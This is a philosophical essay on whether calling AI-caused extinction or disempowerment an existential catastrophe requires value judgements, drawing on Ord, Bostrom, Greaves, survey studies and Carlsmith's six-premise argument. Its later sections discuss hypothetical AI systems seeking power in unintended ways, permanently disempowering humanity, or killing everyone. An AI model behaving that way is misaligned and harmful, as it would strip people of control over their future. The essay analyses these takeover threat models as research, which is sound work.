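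The argument relies on *option value*, the value of being able to choose later with better information. Suppose someone has to choose between a vast future full of modest lives and a small one full of excellent lives. She thinks each is equally likely to be better, and scores the right choice 100 and the wrong one 0. Choosing now has an expected value of 50. If reflection would lead her to the right answer 80% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 80, or 72 if the delay reduces the future's value by a tenth. So she has good reason to avoid anything that forces her to choose now, even though she doesn't know which future is better.

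### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord builds a three-phase plan for humanity around this idea (quoted in *What is existential security*). People first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. They then work out what kind of future would be best, a phase Ord calls the Long Reflection, and start to pursue humanity's potential only after that. In a note that *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces, Ord guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on reflection before making major irreversible changes.

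According to the passages in *Reading List Preview*, Ord thinks reflection should aim to find the true answer to moral questions, if they have one. Failing that, people should look for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they wouldn't converge, they should look for the best conciliation between the remaining views, perhaps by giving different worldviews different galaxies.

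MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", and the long reflection is one version of it. Teenagers who don't know what they want to do with their lives can still see that a good education will keep their options open. Likewise, MacAskill thinks some "societal primary goods" would help a society whatever future its people wanted. The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A viatopia might also keep a wide variety of futures possible and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time.

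Countries could take some steps in this direction soon. For example, *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties on space resources or the rights of digital beings should lapse unless countries renew them, and that countries could temporarily ban anyone from acquiring resources in space.

But keeping options open for centuries would be much harder. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, points out that many small choices routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Bostrom himself warns that an authority able to monitor the whole world could become a permanent repressive regime. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also raises the worry that restricting physical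 progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

The order of the phases is also a problem. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the criticism that reducing existential risk to nearly zero would itself require irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which people were supposed to reflect on first. If so, people have to give up some options before they finish reflecting, and they need a view about which ones matter most.

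### Why counting options isn't enough

Perhaps people could avoid such a view by keeping as many options as possible. In a 2020 interview, Ord described humanity's potential as the set of all futures that people could bring about, which extinction would reduce to one. But he then measured that potential by the value of the best futures people could realistically reach.

He had good reason not to count them, because the number of futures depends on how finely we describe them. Suppose a dictatorship lets people choose only the order in which they visit ten stars, which gives them 3,628,800 options. A free society that could never leave Earth, but could choose among a thousand quite different ways of life, would have far fewer. Most people would still think the free society had more potential, because the differences between its options matter more. But weighting options by how much their differences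 matter again requires a value standard, though perhaps a rough one. Daniel Dewey's idea of counting humanity's remaining options ran into a similar difficulty.

Keeping options open also means keeping bad ones. A society that permanently gives up the ability to create suffering minds has fewer options, but it is hard to see this as a loss of potential unless that ability had some good use.

### What counts as choosing wisely

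Bostrom hopes for a future humanity with great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". Historians could probably agree on whether people had gained technology or become better at avoiding wars, but they might not agree on whether people had become wiser. Suppose that after five centuries of reflection nearly everyone thinks friendship is a primitive habit and prefers to live alone with machines. We can't tell from the four conditions whether these people have learned something and their values have improved, or they have lost something and their values are corrupt.

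We could define corruption by its causes, so that a change of values is corrupt if it results from drugs, threats or lies. This is much closer to a descriptive definition, and people who disagree about friendship might accept it, but someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable. Upbringing, love and fashion also change what people value without giving them arguments, and hardly anyone would call all of those changes corrupt.

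The "better arguments" that are supposed to win in a viatopia raise the same question. In arithmetic, a better argument is one without mistakes, and anyone can check it. In ethics, people who believe in an independent moral truth can define better arguments as those that tend to lead towards it, but people who don't believe in such a truth need another test.

Bostrom imagines a genie who grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even an excellent wish would use up humanity's options, so using up options can't always be a catastrophe. Spending your savings on a house, for example, isn't like being robbed of them. But Bostrom thinks that a badly chosen wish would be a catastrophe, even if everyone agreed to it and nobody was forced. We can explain what was wrong with that wish by judging the future that people got, which requires a value standard, or by saying that they hadn't reflected properly,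 which requires a standard for proper reflection.

Ord takes the first approach. He would let later generations decide whether humanity should turn into something else, but he adds that choosing badly would be another existential catastrophe. He values the ability to choose mainly because it makes a good future more likely.

On that approach, the size of the loss still depends on how the futures compare. Suppose there are ten possible futures instead of two, only one of them is right, and reflection still finds it 80% of the time. Let the right future be worth 100. If every wrong future is worth 0, reflecting is worth 80 and choosing at random is worth 10, so losing the ability to reflect removes 87.5% of the expected value. If every wrong future is worth 70, reflecting is worth 94 and choosing at random is worth 73, a loss of about 22%. With extinction at 0 and Greaves's threshold at 50%,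 only the first loss is an existential catastrophe. So people who postpone deciding which future is best can't entirely postpone deciding how bad it would be to get a different one.

### Uncertainty without an answer

The option-value argument also depends on there being a right answer to find. The woman choosing between the vast future and the small one gained 30 points by waiting because reflection made her more likely to be right.

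Now suppose that neither future is better independently of what she thinks, and that reflection is equally likely to leave her preferring either. When she finishes reflecting, she will get the future she then prefers and score it 100. But she could be just as satisfied if she picked a future by coin toss and then read whatever would make her prefer it. If waiting is still better, it can't be because waiting makes her more likely to be right.

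So the argument works for moral uncertainty, but not for a case like the flat-hunter's, where there is no answer to be unsure about. According to the incoherence objection, human values leave us without an answer, so anyone who replies that we are merely uncertain assumes the objection is false.

Someone who already cares deeply about people governing themselves could lose something by reflecting, even if there is no right answer about what is valuable. If reflection talked her out of that value and no truth about value had required the change, she would, by her present standards, have given up something important for nothing. This is a problem for the argument that, since we don't know whether there is a right answer, we may as well act as if there is, because reflection might find it if it exists and can't lead us to the wrong one if it doesn't. The argument does work for someone who has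 no firm values yet.

### How the order of arguments can matter

Ord's second aim, the answer people would converge on under an ideal process, doesn't require an independent truth. It fits a popular view in metaethics that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value, perhaps after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. But there may be more than one idealized version of her, as with the person whose view of eating meat depended on what she read first.

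Suppose Nadia has no settled view about whether a larger population makes the future better. She first hears an argument in small steps. Adding people with lives worth living, without harming anyone, doesn't make the world worse. Making everyone equally well off, while raising total and average wellbeing, makes it better. By repeating these steps, she concludes that an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a small population of people with wonderful lives. When she later imagines the enormous population in detail, it seems dreary, but she thinks this is because people are bad at imagining large numbers.

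If Nadia had imagined the dreary world first, she would have been certain that it was worse. When she heard the argument later, she would have concluded that one of its steps must be false. In both cases she ends up with the same facts and arguments and makes no obvious mistake, but she reaches opposite conclusions about whether filling the galaxy with modest lives would be a triumph or a waste.

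She gets different results because she accepts each plausible claim unless it conflicts with claims she has already accepted. When several plausible claims can't all be true, she is likely to reject the last one she meets. This could happen with Arrhenius's five conditions for ranking populations. If every set of four is consistent, she would reject whichever condition she met fifth.

She could use a better rule, such as hearing the arguments in every order or waiting until she had heard them all before accepting any. But she would then have to decide how to weigh a convincing general principle against a strong reaction to a particular case, and careful people do this differently. More facts about the world might not help, because both versions of Nadia already agree on them.

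She could also ask which procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but then she would have to decide which kind of reflection to use. She could choose the procedure she favours now, but she may be torn between several, or may later think that she chose badly. It is also not enough that a procedure would give her values that lead her to approve of it, since people recruited by a cult usually approve of how they were recruited.

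If careful people reflect and still disagree, someone who believes in an independent moral truth need only conclude that some of them have false beliefs. But if ideal reflection is what *makes* things valuable, there may be several answers and no reason to prefer one of them.

Even if reflection can lead to several answers, those answers can overlap a lot. Both versions of Nadia would reject a small, miserable and permanent tyranny, and so would nearly any other version of her that had thought carefully. If we treat each version as a separate standard, the every-standard rule settles the case of the tyranny but not that of the galaxy of modest lives. Reflection may therefore leave some of the original indeterminacy, although it could reduce it by ruling out views that depend on factual mistakes.

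Ord's third aim, conciliation, allows for this. Dividing up the galaxies could satisfy both versions of Nadia if each mainly wants some of her preferred kind of future to exist. It would work less well for someone who can't accept slavery anywhere, since she wouldn't agree to let slave owners have the rest of the galaxies, however large her own share.

### Why someone might still want to reflect

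A person with unsettled values can still object to somebody else settling them. Someone who doesn't know whom she wants to marry can object to a forced marriage without assuming there is one right husband for her. She only needs to want, now, to make the choice herself. Similarly, people who don't know what kind of future they want can object to a dictator, or AI systems beyond their control, deciding for them.

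Callard's *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) raises a dilemma that complicates this reply. A person's new values must be either continuous or discontinuous with the ones she already has. If they are continuous, she doesn't seem to be really changing herself, and if they aren't, it is hard to see how the change is her own doing. Nadia's final view depends partly on which argument she happened to hear first, so it isn't entirely her own work. But she can reasonably mind someone choosing her reading to produce the conclusion they want much more than she minds chance affecting her conclusion.

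It is harder to say how much she minds. She can prefer to make up her own mind without thinking that losing the choice would be worse than the gamble in Greaves's test. Many people who would hate to have their values settled for them would not accept a 90% chance of extinction to avoid it, especially if the future they were given was comfortable.

Other reasons for reflecting don't depend on moral truth either. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully about how to do it, even if beauty isn't objective. That seems right, but two painters can both improve through careful thought and end up with very different styles, so the example gives no reason to expect that people who reflect will agree.

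Carlsmith discusses why people who don't believe in objective moral truths might still care about ethics. One reason is that some people simply like their values to be systematic. Another is the risk of *money pumps*, series of trades that exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose the flat-hunter with cyclic preferences has flat B. He will pay £10 to swap it for A, then £10 to swap A for C, and then £10 to swap C for B. He ends up with flat B again and is £30 poorer. This gives him a reason to change at least one of his preferences, but not a reason to change any particular one. Carlsmith thinks that these two reasons may have a role but don't fully capture what feels alive about ethics.

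People can also value reflection for its own sake, as part of a good life or a good society. Losing it would then be bad whatever it might have led to. But this makes reflection one more item in a value standard, and people have to weigh it against health, pleasure and everything else they value. A society that debated for a million years in poverty would do very well on this item and badly on most others. If reflection were the only thing that mattered, there would be no reason to stop reflecting and go on to Ord's third phase.

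### Views that already know what they want

The idea of societal primary goods suggests a more practical defence. People might support reflection because it is useful by many different standards, even if they never agree on what they hope to get from it. The strength of this defence depends on what each group expects reflection to produce. The table shows invented scores for three groups, each judging the outcomes by its own standard.

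| What the group wants | Its own future imposed | A rival's future imposed | Shared reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vast population | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| A small, excellent society | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Obedience to a revealed religion | 100 | 0 | 10 |

If the groups fought over the future and each had a one-in-three chance of winning, fighting would be worth about 33 to each. The first two groups would rather reflect together, although neither thinks reflection is as good as getting its way. The religious group would rather fight, because it already has its answer and expects centuries of open debate to lead people away from it. Telling its members they might be mistaken won't help much if they regard doubt itself as a form of corruption.

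The first two groups' support for reflection also depends on their chances of winning a fight. If the group that wants a vast population had a 70% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 70 to it, so on these scores it would no longer choose reflection. It might still hold back because a war would destroy much of what everyone wants, or because its members think it would be wrong to impose their views.

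Some people will reject the preparations for reflection as well as reflection itself. The anarcho-primitivist in Torres's example wants humanity to return to hunting and gathering, and so would oppose the "far greater technological capabilities" that Bostrom asks for. They would also object to scientific knowledge and material abundance, two of the societal primary goods that Forethought suggests. Someone who thinks that preventing extreme suffering matters most may want to make the worst futures impossible now, even if this also rules out some of the best ones, because she doesn't trust later generations to do it.

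## How far extinction avoids value judgements

People can mostly settle whether extinction has happened without agreeing about values. Someone who wants humanity to go back to hunting and gathering and someone who wants it to settle the galaxy may disagree about everything that "potential" could mean, but they could still agree on whether everybody had died. So extinction seems a safer thing to focus on for people who worry about AI and don't want to defend a theory of value. But calling extinction an existential catastrophe also implies that it would be bad, and far worse than a war or pandemic from which humanity recovers. Whether it would be bad depends more on people's values, and how bad it would be depends on them a great deal.

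### When extinction is premature

Greaves starts with the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species. Like Bostrom, she revises it to exclude humanity's inevitable end in the distant future and its evolution into another species. Replacing "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" doesn't quite work, because people might leave an uninhabitable Earth and live well elsewhere. She ends up with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

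Each of these revisions depends on a view about what matters. Greaves mentions sentience and intelligence because she thinks humans are special in having an unusually high capacity for well-being and in being the only species on Earth with a realistic prospect of settling other planets. But a definition can be descriptive even if the reasons for choosing it are not, and people who reject her reasons can still apply her definition. Similarly, legislators who set the voting age at 18 had to judge when people are mature enough to vote, but an official who applies the law only has to check a date of birth.

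For Bostrom, extinction is premature if it happens before technological maturity, the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. It may be hard to tell how close a civilization is, but doing so doesn't require judging whether the civilization is good. But suppose humanity reaches technological maturity in 2300 and a war kills everyone in 2301. This is not premature extinction in Bostrom's sense, so it can only be an existential catastrophe as a case of subsequent ruination, which requires a judgement that humanity had good prospects and lost them.

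Permanent stagnation is the opposite case, since people survive but the criterion is descriptive. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, imagine people living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, as is near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. So classifying an outcome can require a value judgement when people go extinct and not require one when they survive. People can also agree that an outcome meets a descriptive criterion and still disagree about whether it is bad.

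### What counts as humanity

Defining "humanity" involves more choices than defining "premature" does. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns starts with the ordinary biological meaning, on which humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. She describes several cases in which this meaning seems to miss what people care about. The table compares it with Bostrom's meaning and with the one she adopts, which is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

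| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Humans with reason, culture and flourishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One couple survives a disaster but can't rebuild the population | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| Everyone uploads their mind to a machine, and no biological humans remain | Extinct | Survives | Extinct |

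The middle column follows Bostrom's explanation of "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Victims of the virus would lose that ability but still be human.

Finneron-Burns's own definition is evaluative, because applying it requires deciding whether people are flourishing. It also stretches the word "extinct" a long way, since billions of people would still be alive in the world of wretched lives. We can call that world as bad as extinction, or worse, without calling it extinction. But her cases do show that many people who want humanity to survive want more than the survival of a species. She quotes the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost there, even though the species would survive.

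Definitions also differ on which successors count. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and Convergence Analysis quotes him as including any new kinds of moral agents that humanity gives rise to. A machine that responded to moral reasons without being sentient might therefore count as part of humanity for Ord, though it would not meet Greaves's requirement of sentience. Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants" rather than "Earth-originating intelligent life", because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans had gone. Taken literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would then have a future even though humanity would not.

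These differences matter for AI. Suppose an AI system kills every human being and then builds an advanced civilization. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but the system is intelligent and originated on Earth, so on a literal reading of Bostrom's definition humanity has survived. The outcome could still be a flawed realization, but deciding that requires judging the value of what the system builds. On Greaves's definition, whether humanity has survived depends on whether the system, or anything it creates, can feel, which is a factual question that nobody knows how to answer.

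The claim that AI may cause extinction avoids value judgements most easily if "extinction" means that every human being dies and no more are born. Under this definition, some changes that Bostrom and Greaves wanted to exclude would count as extinction, such as humans evolving into a new species. But evolution is slow, so this makes little difference to claims about what AI might do in the next century. The main exception is mind uploading, because people might agree about everything that had happened to the bodies and still disagree about whether anyone had died.

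### The deaths and the missing generations

Suppose AI systems kill everyone within a week using engineered viruses. Or suppose they give everyone good arguments against having children, without lies or pressure, and the last person dies peacefully of old age 120 years later. Humanity goes extinct in both cases, but only the first involves killing.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct from Being Extinct. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity disappears, and Being Extinct is the state that follows. Nearly every moral view condemns the process in the first case, in which more than eight billion people die against their will. Philosophers disagree much more about the state, and their positions fall into three groups:

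- On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. The virus would be a horror, but there would be nothing bad about people freely deciding not to have children.
- On *further-loss views*, the absence of people afterwards is bad as well. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that, from a utilitarian point of view, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime.
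- On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if there were no more people. Most people who hold such views would still condemn the virus, but would welcome the peaceful ending.

The best-known further-loss view judges outcomes by total welfare. If Earth could support another 10^16 good lives, as Bostrom estimates, eight billion deaths would make up less than a millionth of the loss, even if each counted as the loss of a whole life. The rest would come from the lives that never happened, so whether extinction is bad on this view depends on whether those lives would have been good.

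*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may have no idea whether the future lives prevented by extinction would have been good. Economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years and population forecasts within a few decades, while estimates of the value of the future assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. The paper argues that if we are completely ignorant, we should treat a good future and an equally bad one as equally likely, which gives the long-term future an expected value of zero. Only the deaths of people alive at the time would then count, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth about 8,000 lives instead of 10 billion.

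The argument works only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50.1% chance that the future contains 10^16 good lives and a 49.9% chance that it contains 10^16 equally bad ones. The expected value is then 20 trillion good lives, about 2,500 times the number of people alive today. People generally try to make their lives better, which seems a good enough reason to think the good future is slightly more likely. But if the probabilities were reversed, extinction would be an enormous improvement by the same calculation. Someone who judges by total welfare can therefore be certain about what is valuable while their judgement of extinction still depends on a tiny difference in a very uncertain forecast.

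Some people reject the calculation altogether. On "person-affecting" views, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and never existing is bad for no one. Greaves notes that there are many versions of these views, so it is not clear what they imply about extinction. According to Cremer and Kemp, Finneron-Burns has argued that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents billions of future people from being born. Bostrom also cites James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, at least if it doesn't happen too soon. Someone who agrees with Lenman could accept everything Bostrom says about premature extinction and still see no great loss in most of the cases it covers.

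Other further-loss views don't count lives. Frick thinks humanity has *final value*, or value for its own sake, because of its unique capacities for things like language, moral thought, art and science. Valuing something this way doesn't commit anyone to wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns points out that we can want to preserve the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones, but even a forest doesn't have to keep growing. On this view it would be very bad for humanity to end, but a future with a trillion people at a time need not be much better than one with a billion. Fanciullo argues against adding such values to the welfare of future people, because conflicts over the additional values are inevitable.

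Views that give strong priority to preventing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction is bad, since a world without people contains no human suffering. Knutsson, for example, considers an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good.

David Benatar, the best-known philosopher who thinks humanity should die out, relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. If that is right, a child who is never born avoids all the pain of a life and misses nothing, so coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar also argues for extinction on the separate ground that humans do great harm to other species. Greaves notes that some people think this harm makes early extinction an improvement even when they judge by total welfare. But Benatar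 accepts extinction only if humanity dies out without being killed.

So Sidgwick, Finneron-Burns and Benatar would all condemn an AI system that killed everyone, but they could still disagree about whether the world would be worse overall afterwards. Benatar can call the killing a terrible wrong and still think that the empty world it leaves is better than one with people in it. Bostrom's definition allows for this. It counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, but he says that some might be relatively benign on some theories, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented something worse. He also thinks that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself, in case it decides to do so after long and careful deliberation, which he considers "fairly unlikely".

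### How much worse than losing nearly everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit separated the deaths from the loss of the future by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the first two outcomes differ more than the last two. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so if only deaths matter, the first is 99 times larger. If future lives also matter, and the survivors would recover and have 10^16 good lives to come, the second difference is more than a million times larger. Parfit thought the second difference was very much greater, though he expected most people to consider the first greater.

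Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of the question. They changed the 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The researchers counted people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

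They also varied the question. Some participants read about zebras instead of people, and others about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them. A third group was reminded that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and would have none if everyone died. In a "utopia" version, humanity survived or recovered, then lived for a very long time in a world that was better than today's in every way, with no war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of the people who answered the second question found extinction uniquely bad.

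| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The UK sample had 1,251 participants, the US sample had 855 and the student sample had 196. The last column covers 71 people whom the researchers recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups, and who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. All the differences from the basic question were statistically significant except those for sterilization in the US sample and utopia in this last group.

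The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes differently. In the basic version, this excluded about a sixth of the British participants and a third of the Oxford students. If we include them, 19% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 67% did in the utopia version.

The large change between those versions isn't evidence that people's values are inconsistent, because the utopia version gives them new information. Anyone who cares about the future should think its loss is worse if it would have been wonderful. However, the study can't show how much of the effect comes from the quality of the future, because the utopia text also makes recovery certain and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

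The reminder is more awkward because it roughly doubled the proportion of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, yet contained little they couldn't have worked out for themselves. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that people neglect long-term consequences unless reminded of them, and suggest that more careful reflection might lead more people to agree with Parfit. That may be right, since participants who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also more likely to agree with him. But the study didn't include a reminder about the victims, which might have moved people the other way.

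More recent surveys confirm that most people think extinction would be bad. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that also allowed the answer "neither good nor bad". In 2022, 69% of 185 Americans said that extinction within the next century would be bad, 6% that it would be good and 25% that it would be neither. The results were similar for 143 people in China in 2023 (70%, 9% and 21%) and 251 Americans in 2024 (66%, 7% and 27%). These are small online samples, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Still, about a third of participants didn't think extinction would be bad, which is surprising because most imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. The most strongly endorsed reasons for calling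 extinction bad included the pain of the people who died, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Many people therefore seem to hold some kind of further-loss view, even if they don't give the future as much weight as Parfit did.

It is hard to tell how much weight people give to extinction. In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, 71% gave a higher probability than their own estimate of the risk. At least a third of respondents must have given both answers, which are inconsistent. Some may have agreed with the first statement just to say that extinction is very important. In the 2024 survey, where people had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind law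 and order and ahead of transportation.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to make the size of the loss more vivid by first asking some of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. When then asked the same about human extinction, these participants gave a median threshold of 9.5%, compared with 20% among the rest, but they didn't give extinction any more priority over healthcare, education and other issues. If people had a settled view of how bad extinction would be, a question about a city shouldn't roughly halve their threshold, and a lower threshold should affect their priorities. The incoherence objection therefore also applies to judgements of how bad extinction would be, though it has much less force against the judgement that killing everyone would be bad.

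### Choosing a criterion people can agree on

Researchers can study how to prevent extinction without first settling how bad it would be. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine how 29 directions for technical AI research might each help humanity survive. They focus on human extinction rather than global catastrophes more broadly because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They say that work on future global catastrophes from AI involves a great deal of speculation, and that discussions in computer science can be more focused if people have in mind a concrete outcome that they broadly agree is important.

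Critch and Krueger only need enough people to care about survival for the research to be worth doing. Someone who holds an equivalence view can care about survival as much as Parfit did, though for a different reason. Critch and Krueger don't say that survival is the only thing that matters, or that extinction is free of value judgements. They compare extinction with other global catastrophes, not with prosperous futures in which people have lost control, so their argument isn't a reply to people who think such a future would be as bad as extinction.

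Cremer and Kemp go further and recommend separating the study of extinction risk from the ethics of extinction and from the question of what kinds of society are good. Scientists could then investigate what might kill everyone while philosophers and the public debated the rest. People would also be less likely to confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and according to Cremer and Kemp the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. Separate estimates would also show when forecasters agree about extinction and differ only in which other futures they count as catastrophes.

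But people still have to make value judgements when they decide what a reduction in risk is worth. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If only the deaths of people alive today matter, this is equivalent to saving about eight million lives, and a government might reasonably decide that the loss of privacy and the danger of tyranny outweigh the benefit. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, it is equivalent to saving ten trillion lives, and hardly any harm would seem great enough to outweigh that. Cremer and Kemp accept that people need some debate about values to keep measures against extinction proportionate.

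Greaves has a similar reservation about descriptive definitions in general. She considers two possible advantages of a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, after Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that it might have some. The first is that scientists often avoid openly evaluative language, so a descriptive definition might make the subject easier for them to discuss. Greaves replies that an evaluative concept can still lead people to make separate, more neutral studies of particular events, such as AI systems locking in a set of institutions. The second is that people with different values could agree on which events count, but she doubts that this would help much while they still disagreed about how bad the events were. Such agreement does seem to help with forecasting, because people can compare their estimates only if they are estimating the same thing.

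Greaves also describes how to make an evaluative definition more descriptive, by replacing its evaluative terms with descriptive ones that pick out the cases someone thinks matter most. This usually narrows the definition, and because the choice of cases depends on that person's values, someone else might think the new definition misses the point. We could also define disempowerment this way, for example as a situation in which no group of humans can ever again replace or overrule the systems that run most of the world economy. Forecasters could estimate the probability of that without agreeing on whether it would be bad. The extinction claim's advantage is that nearly every moral view condemns killing everyone alive, while people who agreed that humans had permanently lost control of the economy might still disagree about whether that was terrible.

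## The value premise in arguments for AI catastrophe

Arguments about AI often treat extinction and loss of control as one outcome, which makes it hard to tell how much the conclusion depends on a value judgement about futures in which people survive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith released in April 2021, makes this easier to see by splitting the argument into six premises and putting nearly all of the value judgement in the last.

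### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They also make plans to achieve objectives and understand what they could do with more power. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all concern the period up to 2070.

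| Premise | Probability in 2021 | What someone has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Technical progress and costs |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | What people will want and pay for |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | Engineering, and what the designers intended |
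| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How the systems behave and what it costs |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Who controls what, and whether people could get control back |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | How good or bad the resulting future is |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting the total above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Carlsmith called the original numbers unstable, and found that low and high guesses for each premise gave totals between about 1% and 40%. They are one person's estimates from 2021, useful now mainly for showing how the premises combine.

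The first five premises largely don't depend on a view of what is good. The second uses "incentive" in a neutral sense. If people will buy tables and only flammable ones can be built, there is an incentive to build flammable tables, even though everybody would prefer fire-resistant ones. The third and fourth rely on what the designers intended. In a March 2022 talk published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who cleverly steals the employer's money, which is a misaligned objective. We can tell these apart without a theory of what makes the world better.

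The fifth premise is less purely descriptive, because someone has to decide which kinds of influence count as power. But a descriptive criterion for disempowerment, such as the one about replacing the systems that run the economy, would solve this problem.

Other versions of the argument bring value in earlier. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. As Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Richard Ngo and Adam Bales instead count goals as misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By that definition, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, although nobody would fear it. To define a more dangerous kind of misalignment, Thorstad suggests "catastrophic underweighting", in which a system treats human disempowerment as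 much less bad than it should. Anyone who uses this definition must know how bad disempowerment is to assess the third premise, so they have already brought in much of the sixth. The incoherence objection would then threaten both premises.

### Why disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith focuses on the second to fifth premises and says he hasn't thought very much about the sixth. His loose definition refers to the value of civilization's realistic futures, and he leaves open, in a footnote, how to measure that value. In the 2022 talk, he described the sixth premise as the claim that disempowerment would drastically reduce the expected value of the future, which is close to Greaves's definition. In the report, he also invites readers to substitute their own definition. This keeps the argument from depending on one theory, but two readers can both assign the premise a 95% probability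 while interpreting it differently.

Most of Carlsmith's case consists of doubts about reasons for optimism. He thinks one bad reason is the idea that all sufficiently intelligent systems would come to pursue whatever is truly right, in which case it would matter less who was in charge. If people program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. Another reason is that intelligent systems might converge on cooperation because it benefits them. He finds this harder to evaluate, but thinks it unwise to rely on it when the systems are much more powerful than the people they would cooperate with.

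He also mentions that the systems might be conscious, enjoy their existence, get what they want, or share some of our values, but he doesn't examine these possibilities in detail. These possibilities depend most on the value standard, since happy AI systems could count for a great deal if the standard is total welfare and for nothing if it is human self-government. The remaining 5% has to cover these possibilities and any doubt about how the systems would behave.

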